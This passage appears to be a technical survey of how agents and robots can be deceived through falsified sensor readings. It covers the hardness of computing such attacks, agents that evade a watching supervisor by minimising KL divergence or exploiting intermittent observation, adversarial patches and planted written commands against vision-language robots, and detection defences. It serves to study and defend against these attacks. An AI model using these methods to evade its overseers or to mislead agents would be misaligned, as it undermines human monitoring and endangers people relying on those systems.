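Before the work on decoys, Rahmani and other co-authors studied how an intruder could deceive a security system about where the intruder has been. For example, a visitor to a museum with several rooms off a corridor might be allowed to go only to room E but want to go to room A. Sensors respond as the visitor moves, and the system checks whether an allowed route could have produced the sequence of readings. In a published test case with these two routes, changing two readings is enough to make the trip to A look like a trip to E.

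The alteration and its cost take the same form as in the decoy problem. There is one set of allowed routes and another of routes the intruder may want to take, and either set can be infinite. Without an attack, the system can always distinguish allowed routes from forbidden ones. The intruder wants the lowest-cost alteration that disguises every route in the intruder's set. A route is disguised if the system receives exactly the sequence of readings that some allowed route would produce with unaltered sensors.

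No probabilities are involved, and a disguise must work on every route. Disguise may also be impossible, because the intruder can replace readings but not suppress them. In another test case, the last step of the intruder's route sets off one sensor reading, while the last step of each allowed route sets off two at once, and no replacement can turn one reading into two.

### The hardness proof and a replacement

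The proof posted in 2023 uses the directed multicut problem. Given a network of one-way streets and several pairs of places, the question is whether closing at most k streets can cut every route from the first place of each pair to the second. The reduction turns every street into two parallel passages, one blue and one red, each with its own sensor. Allowed routes connect the two places of a pair through blue passages only. The intruder's routes connect them through at least one red passage. Reporting a red passage as its blue twin costs 1, and every other change has an infinite cost. (As printed, the rule also gives an infinite cost to leaving a reading unchanged, an obvious slip.)

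The proof wrongly assumes that the intruder only has to alter the red passages of the streets in the cut. Suppose a single route leads from s through u to t. Closing either street cuts it, so the smallest cut has size 1. But the intruder may take red then blue, blue then red, or red twice. If only the second street's red passage is reported as blue, the system still detects a route that starts with red, so the intruder has to alter the red passages of both streets.

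In general, the intruder in this construction must alter every red passage on a route between the two places of some pair. A computer can find these passages quickly by searching forwards from the first place in each pair and backwards from the second. The instances in the reduction are therefore easy, so the proof does not establish that the problem is NP-hard.

The problem is still NP-hard, which this report shows with a different, new reduction from 3-SAT. The building has one corridor for each clause, and each corridor has its own sensor at the entrance. Beyond the entrance, a forbidden passage has three doors whose readings are the names of the clause's variables, such as x₁, x₂, x₃. Allowed passages in the same corridor produce the seven patterns of T and F readings that satisfy the clause. For "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", these are all the patterns except F, F, T.

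With n variables, the budget is n. Reporting a variable's name as T or F costs 1, and any other change costs n + 1, which exceeds the budget. The intruder must be able to use the forbidden passage in every corridor, so a disguise has to replace each name with either T or F, consistently throughout the building, so that every clause has a satisfying pattern. Such a disguise exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The proof uses only routes with four doors, so the problem is hard even when routes are short and few.

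### Checking a disguise can be harder than choosing one

When the routes are this short, a computer can check a proposed disguise by listing them. When there are infinitely many routes, it has to decide whether every sequence of readings the intruder might produce could also come from an allowed route. This is the language-inclusion problem for nondeterministic automata, which are machines that may have several possible next states for the same input. The automata here are nondeterministic because two doors that lead to different rooms may give the same reading. The computer must therefore track the set of all positions an allowed route could have reached given the readings so far, and if there are m possible positions, it may encounter up to 2^m such sets.

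Language inclusion is PSPACE-complete in general, so a fast method for checking any disguise is even less likely than a fast method for solving any problem in NP. This also makes it harder to find the minimum-cost disguise, although the 2023 work claims only NP-hardness. Suppose the intruder can walk through two doors in any order and as often as desired, producing the readings a′ and b′, and the only available alteration reports them as a and b. Elsewhere in the building, many doors produce a or b. The alteration works exactly when the allowed routes through those doors can produce every possible sequence of a's and b's. Deciding whether they can is PSPACE-complete, even when every route through those doors is allowed.

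A program with a polynomial amount of memory can also solve the problem by trying alterations one at a time and checking each. Deciding whether a disguise exists within a given budget is therefore PSPACE-complete. In buildings where allowed routes with the same readings always lead to the same position, the checker only has to track one position, so the check is fast. The 3-SAT proof still applies to such buildings, because its allowed passages can branch according to T and F.

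### Computing the cheapest disguise

The published method first builds a deterministic automaton that recognises every sequence no allowed route could have produced. This automaton can be exponentially large. An integer program then selects the alteration, using the same 0/1 variables for the reports as the decoy program. Further 0/1 variables record which combinations of the intruder's progress and the automaton's state can occur. The program forbids every combination in which the intruder has completed a route and the automaton has recognised the sequence.

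Unlike the printed decoy program, this one requires exactly one report for each reading. It also needs no extra constraints for loops, because wrongly marking a combination as possible can only make a disguise look worse.

The first version of the program has a different flaw. It uses 0/1 variables to record which readings each door produces after the alteration, but because of a misprinted inequality, nothing forces any of them to be 1. A solver could set them all to 0, so that the program never tracks the intruder past the start, and report that no alteration is needed. A second version leaves out impossible readings to save time and adds a constraint that the system must treat a sequence as impossible if no listed reading matches a door. This constraint also fixes the flaw, because setting all of a door's variables to 0 now exposes the intruder.

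The larger experiments use a grid of rooms with 14 sensors and 28 readings, where every change costs 1:

| Allowed routes | Intruder's routes | Readings altered | Time to build the program | Time to solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2 | 9 | 7.98 s | 31.24 s |
| 18 | 2 | 17 | 8.39 s | 34.59 s |
| 18 | 4 | No disguise exists | 8.88 s | 41.50 s |

There are 28²⁸ possible alterations, or about 3 × 10⁴⁰, which is far too many to try. Six further cases in a smaller building took less than a second each. Two of these had an infinite set of allowed routes and a solution that required changing readings. The times are encouraging for small buildings, but none of the experiments is designed to make the automaton grow exponentially, which is the method's main risk.

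### Acting deceptively without touching the sensors

An agent can also deceive an observer through its choice of actions alone. *Deception in Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) considers a supervisor who gives the agent a reference policy and watches for deviations. The agent tries to complete a different task while appearing to follow that policy.

They measure how conspicuous the agent is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

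Σ P(h) ln(P(h)/Q(h)),

where h runs over everything the supervisor might see, P(h) is its probability under the agent's actual policy and Q(h) its probability under the reference policy. The divergence is 0 if the two policies look exactly alike. The smaller it is, the more evidence the supervisor needs to distinguish them.

Suppose the reference policy takes corridors A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the agent's own task requires C. If the supervisor can see which corridor the agent takes, always taking C gives a divergence of ln(1/0.1), about 2.3. If the supervisor's camera cannot distinguish B from C, the divergence is only ln(1/0.4), about 0.92. With that camera, an agent that needs C in only 40 per cent of its runs can avoid suspicion altogether by taking A in the rest.

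Partial observation helps the agent, but it makes the best deception harder to compute. When the supervisor sees every state and action, the divergence is a sum with one term per state, which depends on how often the agent visits that state and what it does there. Finding the best policy is then a convex optimisation problem, which computers can solve efficiently. If the supervisor sees only part of the run, the probability of each observed sequence is a sum over all the hidden paths that could have produced it, so the divergence no longer splits into one term per state. Karabag, Ornik and Topcu (2023), in *Exploiting Partial Observability for Optimal Deception*, prove that finding the best deceptive policy is NP-hard in this case.

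As an approximation, Karabag and colleagues use mixture policies, in which the agent draws one of several complete policies at the start and follows it throughout. The probability of each observed sequence is then a weighted average of its probabilities under the individual policies, so the divergence is a convex function of the weights. Their algorithm converges to the best mixture.

They also found that if both the agent's moves and the supervisor's observations are deterministic, a randomised algorithm generates a path in polynomial time and achieves the optimal value. The agent's path should still be random, as the corridor example shows. Suppose the supervisor can distinguish all three corridors and the agent only has to avoid A. Always taking B gives a divergence of ln(1/0.3), or about 1.2. Taking B three times out of four and C otherwise, in the same proportion as the reference policy,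 reduces it to about 0.92.

Karabag and colleagues showed in 2019 that designing a reference policy to counter deception is NP-hard for the supervisor, even when the supervisor sees everything.

Supervisors may also watch only some of the time. In *Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation*, Puthumanaillam, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2025) study an agent that learns during the run to deceive a supervisor who looks at irregular intervals within known bounds. For example, if looks are always at least ten steps apart, the agent can pursue its own task after each look, as long as it returns to somewhere plausible before the supervisor could look again.

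## Do such attacks work on agents that track beliefs or learn their behaviour?

False readings can steer both agents that track beliefs and agents that learn their behaviour, in some cases as reliably as they steer a robot that follows a table. But the attacker can seldom calculate the best attack in advance, and when that isn't possible, the owner has no proven upper bound on how often attacks succeed.

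### How a false reading reverses a belief

An agent that tracks beliefs keeps a probability b(s) for each state s. After taking action a and receiving reading o, it computes new probabilities with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ P(s, a, s′) b(s) / K, where the sum runs over all states s.

The sum is the probability that the action has brought the agent to s′. The sensors may be noisy here, so O(o | s′) is the probability of reading o in state s′. It gives more weight to states in which o is likely. K rescales the results to add up to 1.

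In the tiger problem, a standard test for planners, an agent faces two closed doors with a tiger behind one of them. Each time the agent listens, it hears the tiger on the left or the right, and the sound is correct with probability 0.85. Suppose the tiger is on the left and the agent initially considers both sides equally likely. A true reading raises its belief in "left" from 0.5 to 0.85, while a false reading lowers it to 0.15, so the agent then assigns a probability of 0.85 to the wrong side.

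Hearing "left" multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, and hearing "right" divides them by the same number. Replacing one reading with the other therefore changes the odds by a factor of about 32, whatever the agent believed before. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) derives the same number as an upper limit on the ratio between the true and the deceived belief. The ratio approaches 32 only when the agent has already almost ruled out the truth, and then a false reading hardly affects its decision. Earlier true readings give some protection. After the agent hears "left" twice, its belief in "left" is 0.97, and the attacker needs three false readings to lower it to 0.15.

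An attacker who acts from the start can choose where the agent goes. Suppose the agent opens a door once it is 95 per cent sure where the tiger is, which takes two more readings for one side than for the other. If the tiger is equally likely to be on either side, the agent opens the right-hand door in half of all runs without an attack. If the attacker reports every "right" as "left", the agent hears "left" twice and always opens the right-hand door. If the attacker swaps the two readings, the agent opens the tiger's door with probability 0.85²/(0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, compared with 0.03 without an attack. Both are ordinary offline attacks, although Zhang and Zhu do not calculate either.

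A false reading can also leave the agent unable to update its belief. In the model of Rahmani and colleagues, the state determines the reading exactly, so a false reading may be impossible in every state that the agent still considers possible. K is then 0, and Bayes' rule gives no new belief. What happens next depends on the programmer, who might have the agent keep its old belief, start afresh or stop.

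### Why the product chain can become infinite

When an agent acts on beliefs, each state of the product chain is a pair of a world state and a belief. In the tiger example the chain is still finite. The agent's belief depends only on the difference between the number of "left" and "right" readings, and the agent stops listening when that difference reaches two. Its belief in "left" can be only 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 or 0.97, so a finite-state controller with five memory nodes reproduces the agent exactly.

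If the tiger sometimes changed sides between listens, recent readings would count for more than old ones, so their order would matter too. The number of possible beliefs could then double with every listen. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) restates the standard result that a POMDP is equivalent to an MDP whose states are beliefs. Even with two world states, that MDP can have infinitely many states. The equations for the misleading probability need one unknown for every pair, so a computer cannot list them all.

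A finite-state controller can approximate such an agent by rounding its beliefs, with one memory node for each rounded belief. For each node and possible reading, the programmer updates the belief with Bayes' rule and sets the controller to move to the node closest to the result. For a single yes-or-no fact, 101 nodes cover every whole percentage. For a robot's position in a 5 × 5 grid, even rounding to multiples of 10 per cent gives about 131 million beliefs, though the robot may reach only a few of them. A simpler approximation stores only the last few readings. With eight possible colours and three stored readings, it needs about 500 nodes.

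The MILP can then find the best alteration against the approximate agent, but the real agent may behave differently. If the real agent's belief is close to the point where it changes its action, a small rounding error can send the two agents down different corridors, where they receive different readings. The computed probability of misleading the approximate agent is therefore only an estimate for the real one, and an owner cannot use it as a proven upper bound.

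### What false readings cost two planners

Zhang and Zhu considered three ways of planning with beliefs. Value iteration calculates the best action for every belief over a limited number of steps. Function approximation uses a small neural network to estimate the values that value iteration computes. Online tree search simulates many possible futures from the current belief before each action. Zhang and Zhu discussed how false readings would affect value iteration but tested only the other two methods.

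Zhang and Zhu used function approximation for the tiger problem, where the agent's reward is -1 for listening, 10 for opening the safe door and -20 for opening the tiger's door. They used tree search to control a rover on a map with eight rocks. The rover can check from a distance whether a rock is good, though less reliably from further away, and it earns a reward for sampling good rocks and for leaving the map. Zhang and Zhu made the readings less accurate, random or always false. In the tiger problem, the less accurate readings were correct 60 per cent of the time instead of 85.

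| | Unaltered | Less accurate | Random | Always false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger: average total reward | 4.90 | −3.01 | −9.96 | −20.47 |
| Tiger: wrong doors in 1,000 runs | 105 | 376 | 479 | 999 |
| Tiger: average number of listens | 1.33 | 1.42 | 5.20 | 1.28 |
| Rover: average total reward | 23.42 | 21.34 | 15.68 | 10.04 |
| Rover: average rocks sampled | 1.34 | 1.15 | 0.57 | 0.00 |

Random readings made the agent's choice of door little better than chance. They also kept contradicting each other, so the agent kept listening, and it incurred a penalty each time. These penalties account for about half of its average loss of 9.96. An agent that knew the readings were useless would have opened a door immediately and lost only 5 on average.

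Readings that are always false do the most harm, but only because the agent trusts them. An agent that knew about the deception would learn as much from a sensor that is always wrong as from one that is always right. This attack is stronger than any fixed rule for altering the readings. The unaltered sound is wrong 15 per cent of the time, so swapping "left" and "right" would give the agent a true reading in those cases. To make every reading false, the attacker has to know where the tiger is.

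Zhang and Zhu gave the rover's tree search more simulations and a finer approximation of the belief, but this had very little effect on the reward because the planner was already choosing sensible actions given the altered readings.

One rover result is hard to explain. In 500 runs where every reading was false, the rover received 1,650 readings that made bad rocks look good. It sampled none of these rocks and headed almost straight for the exit. A planner that relies on its readings should have sampled at least some of them, so the result may partly reflect how the experiment was programmed.

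None of these attacks is designed to steer the agent to a chosen destination. Zhang and Zhu measured how much reward the agents lost, and they set no budget. In one variant, they represented the penalty for deception as a reward of 1 to the rover for every false reading. The rover then checked rocks 36 times per run instead of 5 to collect this reward. Such a penalty must be deducted from the attacker's resources, as it is with the budget B, not added to the victim's reward.

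### Luring a trained agent to a chosen state

Many agents choose actions with a neural network instead of a table or an explicit belief. Through reinforcement learning, the network learns by trial and error to turn images into actions that earn reward. Attackers can exploit this kind of agent with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly, often invisibly to people, to make the network respond differently. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's internal parameters, while in a black-box attack, the attacker knows only its inputs and outputs.

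The "enchanting attack" in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) was an early use of altered images to bring an agent to a chosen state. The attacker learns to predict how a video game will look after a given series of moves and searches for a series that leads to the target. It then alters the current image so that the agent makes the first of these moves, and plans again from the resulting state.

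They tested the attack on five Atari games. In three of them, it succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in the other two, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate. The targets were states reached by a random series of moves, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could lead the agent to any state. The search also assumes that every altered image will produce the intended move. Planning again at each step corrects some failures but does not make the plan optimal.

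Lin and colleagues also studied an attacker who may alter only a limited number of images, which resembles a total budget. They wrote the problem of choosing when to attack as a mixed-integer program but found it too difficult to solve, so they used a simple rule of attacking when the agent strongly prefers one action. Altering an average of a quarter of the images reduced the agent's reward as much as altering all of them.

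The attack can also be treated as a decision process when the agent has learned its policy, provided that the policy no longer changes. *RAT* (2024) proves that the best attack on such an agent is the solution to an MDP in which the attacker's actions are the false states it shows the agent.

Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026), in *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the same idea for systems that combine several learned components. Their example is a self-driving car with six modes, including lane keeping, decelerating, parking and stopped. The attacker knows how the car switches between modes but knows little about the networks that analyse its sensor data. Let q(s, a) be the probability that the attacker can make the car take action a in mode s. If the attempt fails, the car behaves as it normally would. The probability of moving from s to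 s′ when the attacker tries to induce a is then

q(s, a) × [1 if a leads to s′, otherwise 0] + (1 − q(s, a)) × (normal probability of moving from s to s′).

These probabilities define an MDP with only six states, which standard methods solve exactly. Suppose the attacker wants the car to stop and can induce a stop more easily while it is parking than while it is decelerating. Other things being equal, the attacker should switch the car from lane keeping to parking rather than decelerating, even if lane keeping uses none of the vulnerable sensors. (The paper's printed text reverses this comparison.) The solution is optimal only if the values of q are right, and Choi and colleagues report no measured success rates. They also assume that a failed attack has no effect, although in practice it might cause a third action that nobody intended.

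Other attackers learn how to choose their actions. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on teams of agents. At each step, the method selects one agent and a harmful action for it, then alters that agent's reading to induce the action. It needs no access to the agents' networks, because it trains other networks to imitate them and uses those to compute the alterations. But it must control the agents' actions while it is learning.

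In four games with small teams, the attack reduced the team's win rate from 100 per cent to 0. In two games with larger teams, it reduced the win rate to 22 and 28 per cent, and adding random noise to every agent's readings worked slightly better. Teams trained to withstand attacks did about as badly. The attacker chooses individual actions here, but it aims to lower the team's reward, not to bring the team to a particular state.

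### Navigation robots and robot arms

The closest learned counterpart to the beacon robot is one that recognises places with a camera. *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) studies attacks that make such a robot mistake where it is. In *AdvNav*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) attack agents that follow spoken-style directions through simulated buildings. They add patterns resembling fog or dust to the camera images and refine these patterns using only the agent's outputs. The attack made one model fail on 49.7 per cent of the routes it could complete without interference, and two versions of another model fail on 66.0 and 87.3 per cent of theirs. It does not steer the agent to a chosen place.

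An attacker can use signs to choose what an agent does. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written commands in view of drones and vehicles controlled by models that process both images and text. The attack succeeded in up to 72.8 per cent of cases for drone landing, 81.8 per cent for driving and 95.5 per cent for tracking an object from the air, and in at least 87 per cent in the best case on a real robotic vehicle. The attacker knows the model's task and standing instructions but not its parameters. Checking the camera for tampering would not reveal the attack, because the camera correctly shows a sign that is really there.

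Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *FreezeVLA* (2025) uses white-box changes to images to make these models stop acting, which is the simplest outcome to impose. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents printed patches that look like ordinary pictures and push the robot towards an action the attacker chooses. It reports success rates of 79 to 100 per cent, but counts every failed task as a success for the attacker. One of the two models tested failed 23.5 per cent of its tasks without a patch and 39.5 per cent with a harmless one.

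The share of steps at which the robot took the attacker's chosen action is a better measure of control. For the same model, this share was 25.0 per cent without a patch, 67.3 per cent under the black-box attack and 82.0 per cent under the white-box attack. A real robot arm stopped when the experimenters put the patch in view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

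Making a robot complete a different task is harder, because a whole series of movements has to succeed. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses one fixed image change throughout the run, so the attack is offline. Earlier methods matched the robot's movements to a recording of the target task. But the image change also alters where the arm goes, so the arm soon reaches positions where the recorded movements are wrong. Ye and colleagues therefore run the attack repeatedly while designing it. They give the same model the attacker's instruction at the positions the arm reaches, and use its output to adjust the image change.

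An adjustment to a fixed image change can help at one stage and hurt at another, as with a fixed alteration that has to work at two red junctions. Ye and colleagues reduced this problem by concentrating on the point where the arm gets stuck while still checking the earlier stages. The share of design rounds that lost progress fell from 21.9 to 7.7 per cent.

In simulation, changes to the whole image made the robot complete the attacker's task in 85.2 per cent of runs across five models, and in 75.9 per cent when the objects were in arrangements not used to design the attack. A printed patch made a real robot arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for the earlier method. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an attack that redirects such robots by changing the written instruction instead of the image.

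### Why there are no proofs of optimality

The exact method for the beacon robot depends on a short list of possible readings. The agents in the Atari experiments receive images of 84 × 84 pixels. If each pixel has 256 shades of grey, the number of possible images has about 17,000 digits, so no program can have a 0/1 variable for each possible false reading. Attackers instead limit how much they change each image, or how large a patch they use, and improve the change step by step. This may find a good attack, but not necessarily the best one.

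Knowledge of the agent also helps an attacker less than it did with the beacon robot. A finite-state controller's table lists its response to every reading. With a network's parameters, an attacker can compute its response to any one image, but can't list all the images that would produce a desired action. Attacks can become much weaker when the attacker knows less. When Ye and colleagues tried their patches on a variant of the model they were designed for, at most 12 per cent of runs succeeded. Rewording the user's instruction made little difference in one set of tests, but in another it reduced the attack's success rate from 72.8 to 19.6 per cent. Han and colleagues' black-box attack doesn't need internal access, but it needs about 200,000 queries per patch. An owner who audits the robot has full access and can run as many queries as necessary.

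The lack of an upper bound is a bigger problem for the owner than for the attacker. On the five simulated models, the earlier method redirected 46.9 per cent of runs, and Ye and colleagues' method redirected 85.2 per cent under the same limit on image changes. An owner who had tested only with the earlier method would have greatly underestimated the risk, and a still better method may exist.

One earlier bound, the success rate of the best policy that sees the true state, still applies to any agent, whether it tracks beliefs or has learned its behaviour. Computing it requires a finite model of the world, which nobody has for a robot arm on a cluttered table. Even with such a model, the bound would be of little use there, because it could hardly be much below the real arm's success rate of 14 in 15 trials when told to pick up the watch.

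## How can a designer detect or withstand such attacks?

A designer who has a finite model of the world and the controller can compute the best attack before an adversary does, and secure the readings that attack depends on. If the adversary can still falsify other readings, the agent can look for contradictions between its readings, its actions and its map. It can also choose actions that have acceptable results even when the readings are false, though this caution sometimes makes it perform much worse when nobody is attacking.

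### Auditing the sensors

The owner of a sensor network can run the mixed-integer program once for each budget and compare the results. In the 5 × 5 grid, the highest probability of misleading the agent jumps from 0.085 to 0.720 at a budget of 1, so the owner can see that a single reading is a serious weakness.

The owner can also compute the smallest budget the adversary would need for a given success rate. The program minimises the cost of the alteration, subject to a misleading probability of at least r. In the example with u and v, if each change costs 1, the adversary needs 1 unit to succeed half the time and 2 units to succeed 80 per cent of the time. No budget is enough for 95 per cent. The program must set z to 0 in trapped states here too, because otherwise the solver can meet the threshold with false probabilities and return a cost of 0.

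To test a protection, the owner fixes x(o, o) = 1 for the protected reading and solves the program again. With a budget of 2, the example gives:

| Protected reading | Best remaining alteration | Misleading probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | o₁ and o₂ swapped | 0.90 |
| o₂ | o₁ reported as o₂ | 0.72 |
| o₁ | o₂ reported as o₁ | 0.10 |
| Both | None | 0.08 |

Making o₁ unalterable, for example with a beacon that cryptographically signs its signals, reduces the adversary's best result from 0.90 to 0.10. Securing o₂ instead reduces it only to 0.72. The best attack alters both readings, so the owner could not have determined which one to secure from a list of altered readings.

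Testing the readings one at a time can also be misleading. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, each with its own reading, and a false reading at either one sends it to the decoy. If the adversary can alter only one reading, securing one junction doesn't help, because the adversary can use the other, but securing both stops the attack. The owner therefore has to test sets of readings. Seven alterable readings have only 128 subsets, but each subset needs its own audit.

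An audit with a heuristic attack gives only a lower bound on the risk, because a better attack may exist. In the knapsack example, the greedy method reaches a risk of 0.225, but an adversary can reach 0.25. An owner who tolerates a risk of 0.24 and relies on the greedy method would therefore approve a network that exceeds this limit. A solver's upper bound covers every alteration within the budget, so the owner can approve the network as soon as the bound falls below the tolerated risk.

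It makes sense to start with the polynomial-time linear program for an online attacker without a total budget, since its result also bounds every fixed alteration. With o₁ secured, the bound in the example is 0.10, so the owner doesn't need the mixed-integer program.

Such a certificate is reliable only if the model is accurate. If two red beacons share one reading in the model but a saboteur can repaint just one of them, the real risk may be higher than the bound. It may also be higher if the installed controller differs from the audited one.

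### Checking readings against actions and the map

An agent with a map can keep a set of the states it might be in. After each action, it replaces the set with all states the action could have led to, then removes those that don't match the new reading. If no state is left, either the map or the reading is wrong.

Suppose the robot in the example with u and v makes this check and stops when it finds a contradiction. Under the swap, a robot at v receives o₁, concludes that it is at u and plays E. It expects to reach the goal or the decoy next, but returns to s₀, which is impossible from u. It therefore stops, and the adversary loses the benefit of the loop. At u, however, the robot receives o₂, concludes that it is at v and plays N. It discovers the contradiction only after reaching the decoy. The check therefore reduces the adversary's best result only from 0.90 to 0.72.

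Other false readings are possible but suspiciously frequent. Fahim and colleagues measure this kind of evidence with a detection value,

p_attack/(p_attack + p_normal),

where p_attack is the probability that the attacked system produces a certain run, and p_normal is the probability that the normal system produces the sequence of events that the supervisor receives in that run.

In the self-driving car example, the gap to the car in front starts at two cells. In each step, it shrinks with probability 0.1, grows with probability 0.1 and otherwise stays the same. When the gap is one cell, the supervisor forbids the rear car to close it, so the probability that it grows rises to 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. The attacker reports "the gap grew" immediately after the gap shrinks to one cell. The supervisor then receives "shrank, grew" every time this happens, instead of one time in nine. The sequence is nine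 times as likely under attack, which gives a detection value of 0.9.

A system is detectable at level λ (above 0.5) if the value measuring evidence of an attack is at least λ for every attack and every run that comes within one step of the unsafe state, while the supervisor can still prevent that last step. To compute the lowest value, the method of Fahim and colleagues builds a graph that follows the normal and attacked systems side by side. Each arrow's weight is the logarithm of its probability under attack divided by its normal probability. Adding these logarithms multiplies the ratios, so the shortest path gives the attack that leaves the least evidence. If the graph has a loop with a negative total weight, an attacker can repeat it until almost no evidence is left, and the system is not detectable at any level. The running time grows at most with the fourth power of |X||Q|, the number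 of system states times the number of supervisor states.

For the cars, the lowest value is 0.9 over all attacks in the class, including one in which the attacker does not falsify a reading until the second approach. The method assumes the defender knows the probabilities of all events. It also assumes the attacker follows a deterministic rule and never inserts an event the supervisor has disabled.

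A detection value of 0.9 means that an alarm is right 90 per cent of the time only if attacks are as common as normal runs. If one run in a thousand is under attack, the chance of an attack after "shrank, grew" is 9/(9 + 999), or less than 1 per cent. The alarm would also go off after one in nine normal approaches.

Random attacks, which Fahim and colleagues do not consider, leave less evidence. If an attacker inserts the false event after one approach in ten, chosen at random, "shrank, grew" becomes only 1.8 times as likely as normal, and the detection value is 0.64. The attack takes longer to cause a crash, but an attacker may accept the delay to be harder to detect.

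### Attacks built to pass the tests

An illusory attack makes the sequence of readings look statistically normal. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the attack that most reduces the victim's reward while keeping the Kullback–Leibler divergence between normal and attacked sequences below a limit ε. If the divergence is 0, the attack is a perfect illusion, and no test of the agent's readings and actions can detect it better than guessing.

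In the smallest example, the world starts in one of two states, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and the victim must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the victim's average reward from 1 to 0. However, the reading for the rarer state then appears in two thirds of runs instead of one third, so the victim can detect the attack after enough runs. In the perfect illusion, the attacker lies every time in the rarer state and half the time in the more common one. The reading for the rarer state then appears with probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, the same as without an attack. The victim's average reward is 1/6, so the attack is only slightly less damaging when it is undetectable.

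For longer runs, Franzmeyer and colleagues constructed perfect illusions by drawing a false starting state and simulating the world from there. The simulation responds to the victim's real actions, so the readings are always consistent with how the world works. They also trained attacks that allow a small divergence. In four simulated control tasks, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent caught earlier kinds of attack almost every time, but rarely caught the trained illusions. Ten people who watched videos of two of the tasks also recognised the earlier attacks. Their answers did not differ significantly between illusions and normal runs, but a study this small could have missed a difference.

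These attackers can alter the readings differently at every step and at random. An adversary limited to one fixed alteration has less freedom, but in a symmetrical world it can still create a perfect illusion. Suppose a robot enters the west or east wing of a building with probability 1/2 each. Its goal is at the north end of the west wing and the south end of the east wing, and the opposite ends are decoys that give the same reading as the goal. If the adversary swaps the readings "west" and "east", the robot always goes to a decoy, yet it receives each reading as often as before.

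An agent facing a perfect illusion needs evidence that the attacker does not control. An earlier version of the work, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures*, concluded that agents must seek "realism feedback". Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest protecting the sensor hardware and the channels that carry the readings, because software defences may not be enough.

Checking sensor readings against physical laws can limit the harm from plausible false readings, if the laws also involve quantities the attacker can't set. Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow*, tested this with six years of data from pedestrian counters in Melbourne. As many people must leave a street junction as enter it, apart from known entrances and exits. Adding this rule to the detector reduced the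 worst undetected error in the estimated flows by 54 per cent when the attacker controlled one counter, but by only 19 per cent when the attacker controlled a third of them. Counters covered 1.18 per cent of the walkable streets, which left the attacker many false flows to choose from. The percentages are based on the largest errors an optimising attacker found, so a better attack might change them.

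An agent can also make small test movements to help expose an attack. Tian, Li and Zhong (2026), in *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems*, divide the sensors into trusted and suspicious ones. They use the trusted readings and the known limits on noise to work out which states the system could be in. If a suspicious sensor reports a value that none of these states could produce, the method flags that sensor as under attack. As long as the noise stays within its limits, the method never flags a sensor that isn't under attack.

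A clever attacker keeps its false readings inside that set, so the method adds small test movements that push the true readings away from those the attacker would fake. Tian and colleagues validated it in simulations of a drone with falsified satellite and laser measurements. In their model, the attacker predicts the drone's movements from its usual control rule and doesn't anticipate the test movements. An attacker who watches the drone could adjust. The method also needs at least one trusted sensor to compare the readings with. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes another system that uses active tests. In a simulated pole-balancing task, it outperformed methods that only filter out bad readings, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors.

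### Planning for false readings

The agent can follow a policy that limits the damage from an attack instead of trying to detect it. McMahan and colleagues treat this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then responds with the best attack on it. They prove that when the attacker can falsify readings, finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard for any fixed error ε. This holds even if both sides ignore the past.

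The problem remains hard even when the agent knows exactly which attack it will face. If the attack makes many junctions look red, the agent must find one response that works at as many of them as possible, which is the NP-hard problem of choosing a memoryless policy. For the decoy problem, even checking a proposed controller is hard, because the check must cover every alteration within the attacker's budget.

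McMahan and colleagues also identify cases that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In all of them, the attacker may change the state, the agent's action or its reward, but the agent sees the true state, so these cases don't cover false sensor readings. For runs of fixed length, the method works backward from the last step. At each step, it computes the attacker's best response to each action and picks the action with the best outcome for the agent. Because the attacker sees each action before responding, the agent gains nothing by acting at random.

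Finding a defence can be easy in particular cases, even though the problem is hard in general. In the 10 × 10 grid with lava, where the attacker can act only in two unguarded corners, the defence is to take a route between them. The agent then still earns a total of 3, the same as without an attack. On its original route, the most damaging attack, which changes the agent's actions instead of its readings, reduces that total to −160.

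The robot in the example with u and v can protect itself by ignoring its sensors. If it plays E everywhere, it reaches the decoy with probability 0.10 however the readings are altered, even by an online attacker. The original controller reaches the decoy with probability 0.08 when there is no attack, so ignoring the sensors raises that probability by 0.02. No controller can guarantee a probability below 0.10 against an adversary who can report o₁ as o₂, because u and v then look the same.

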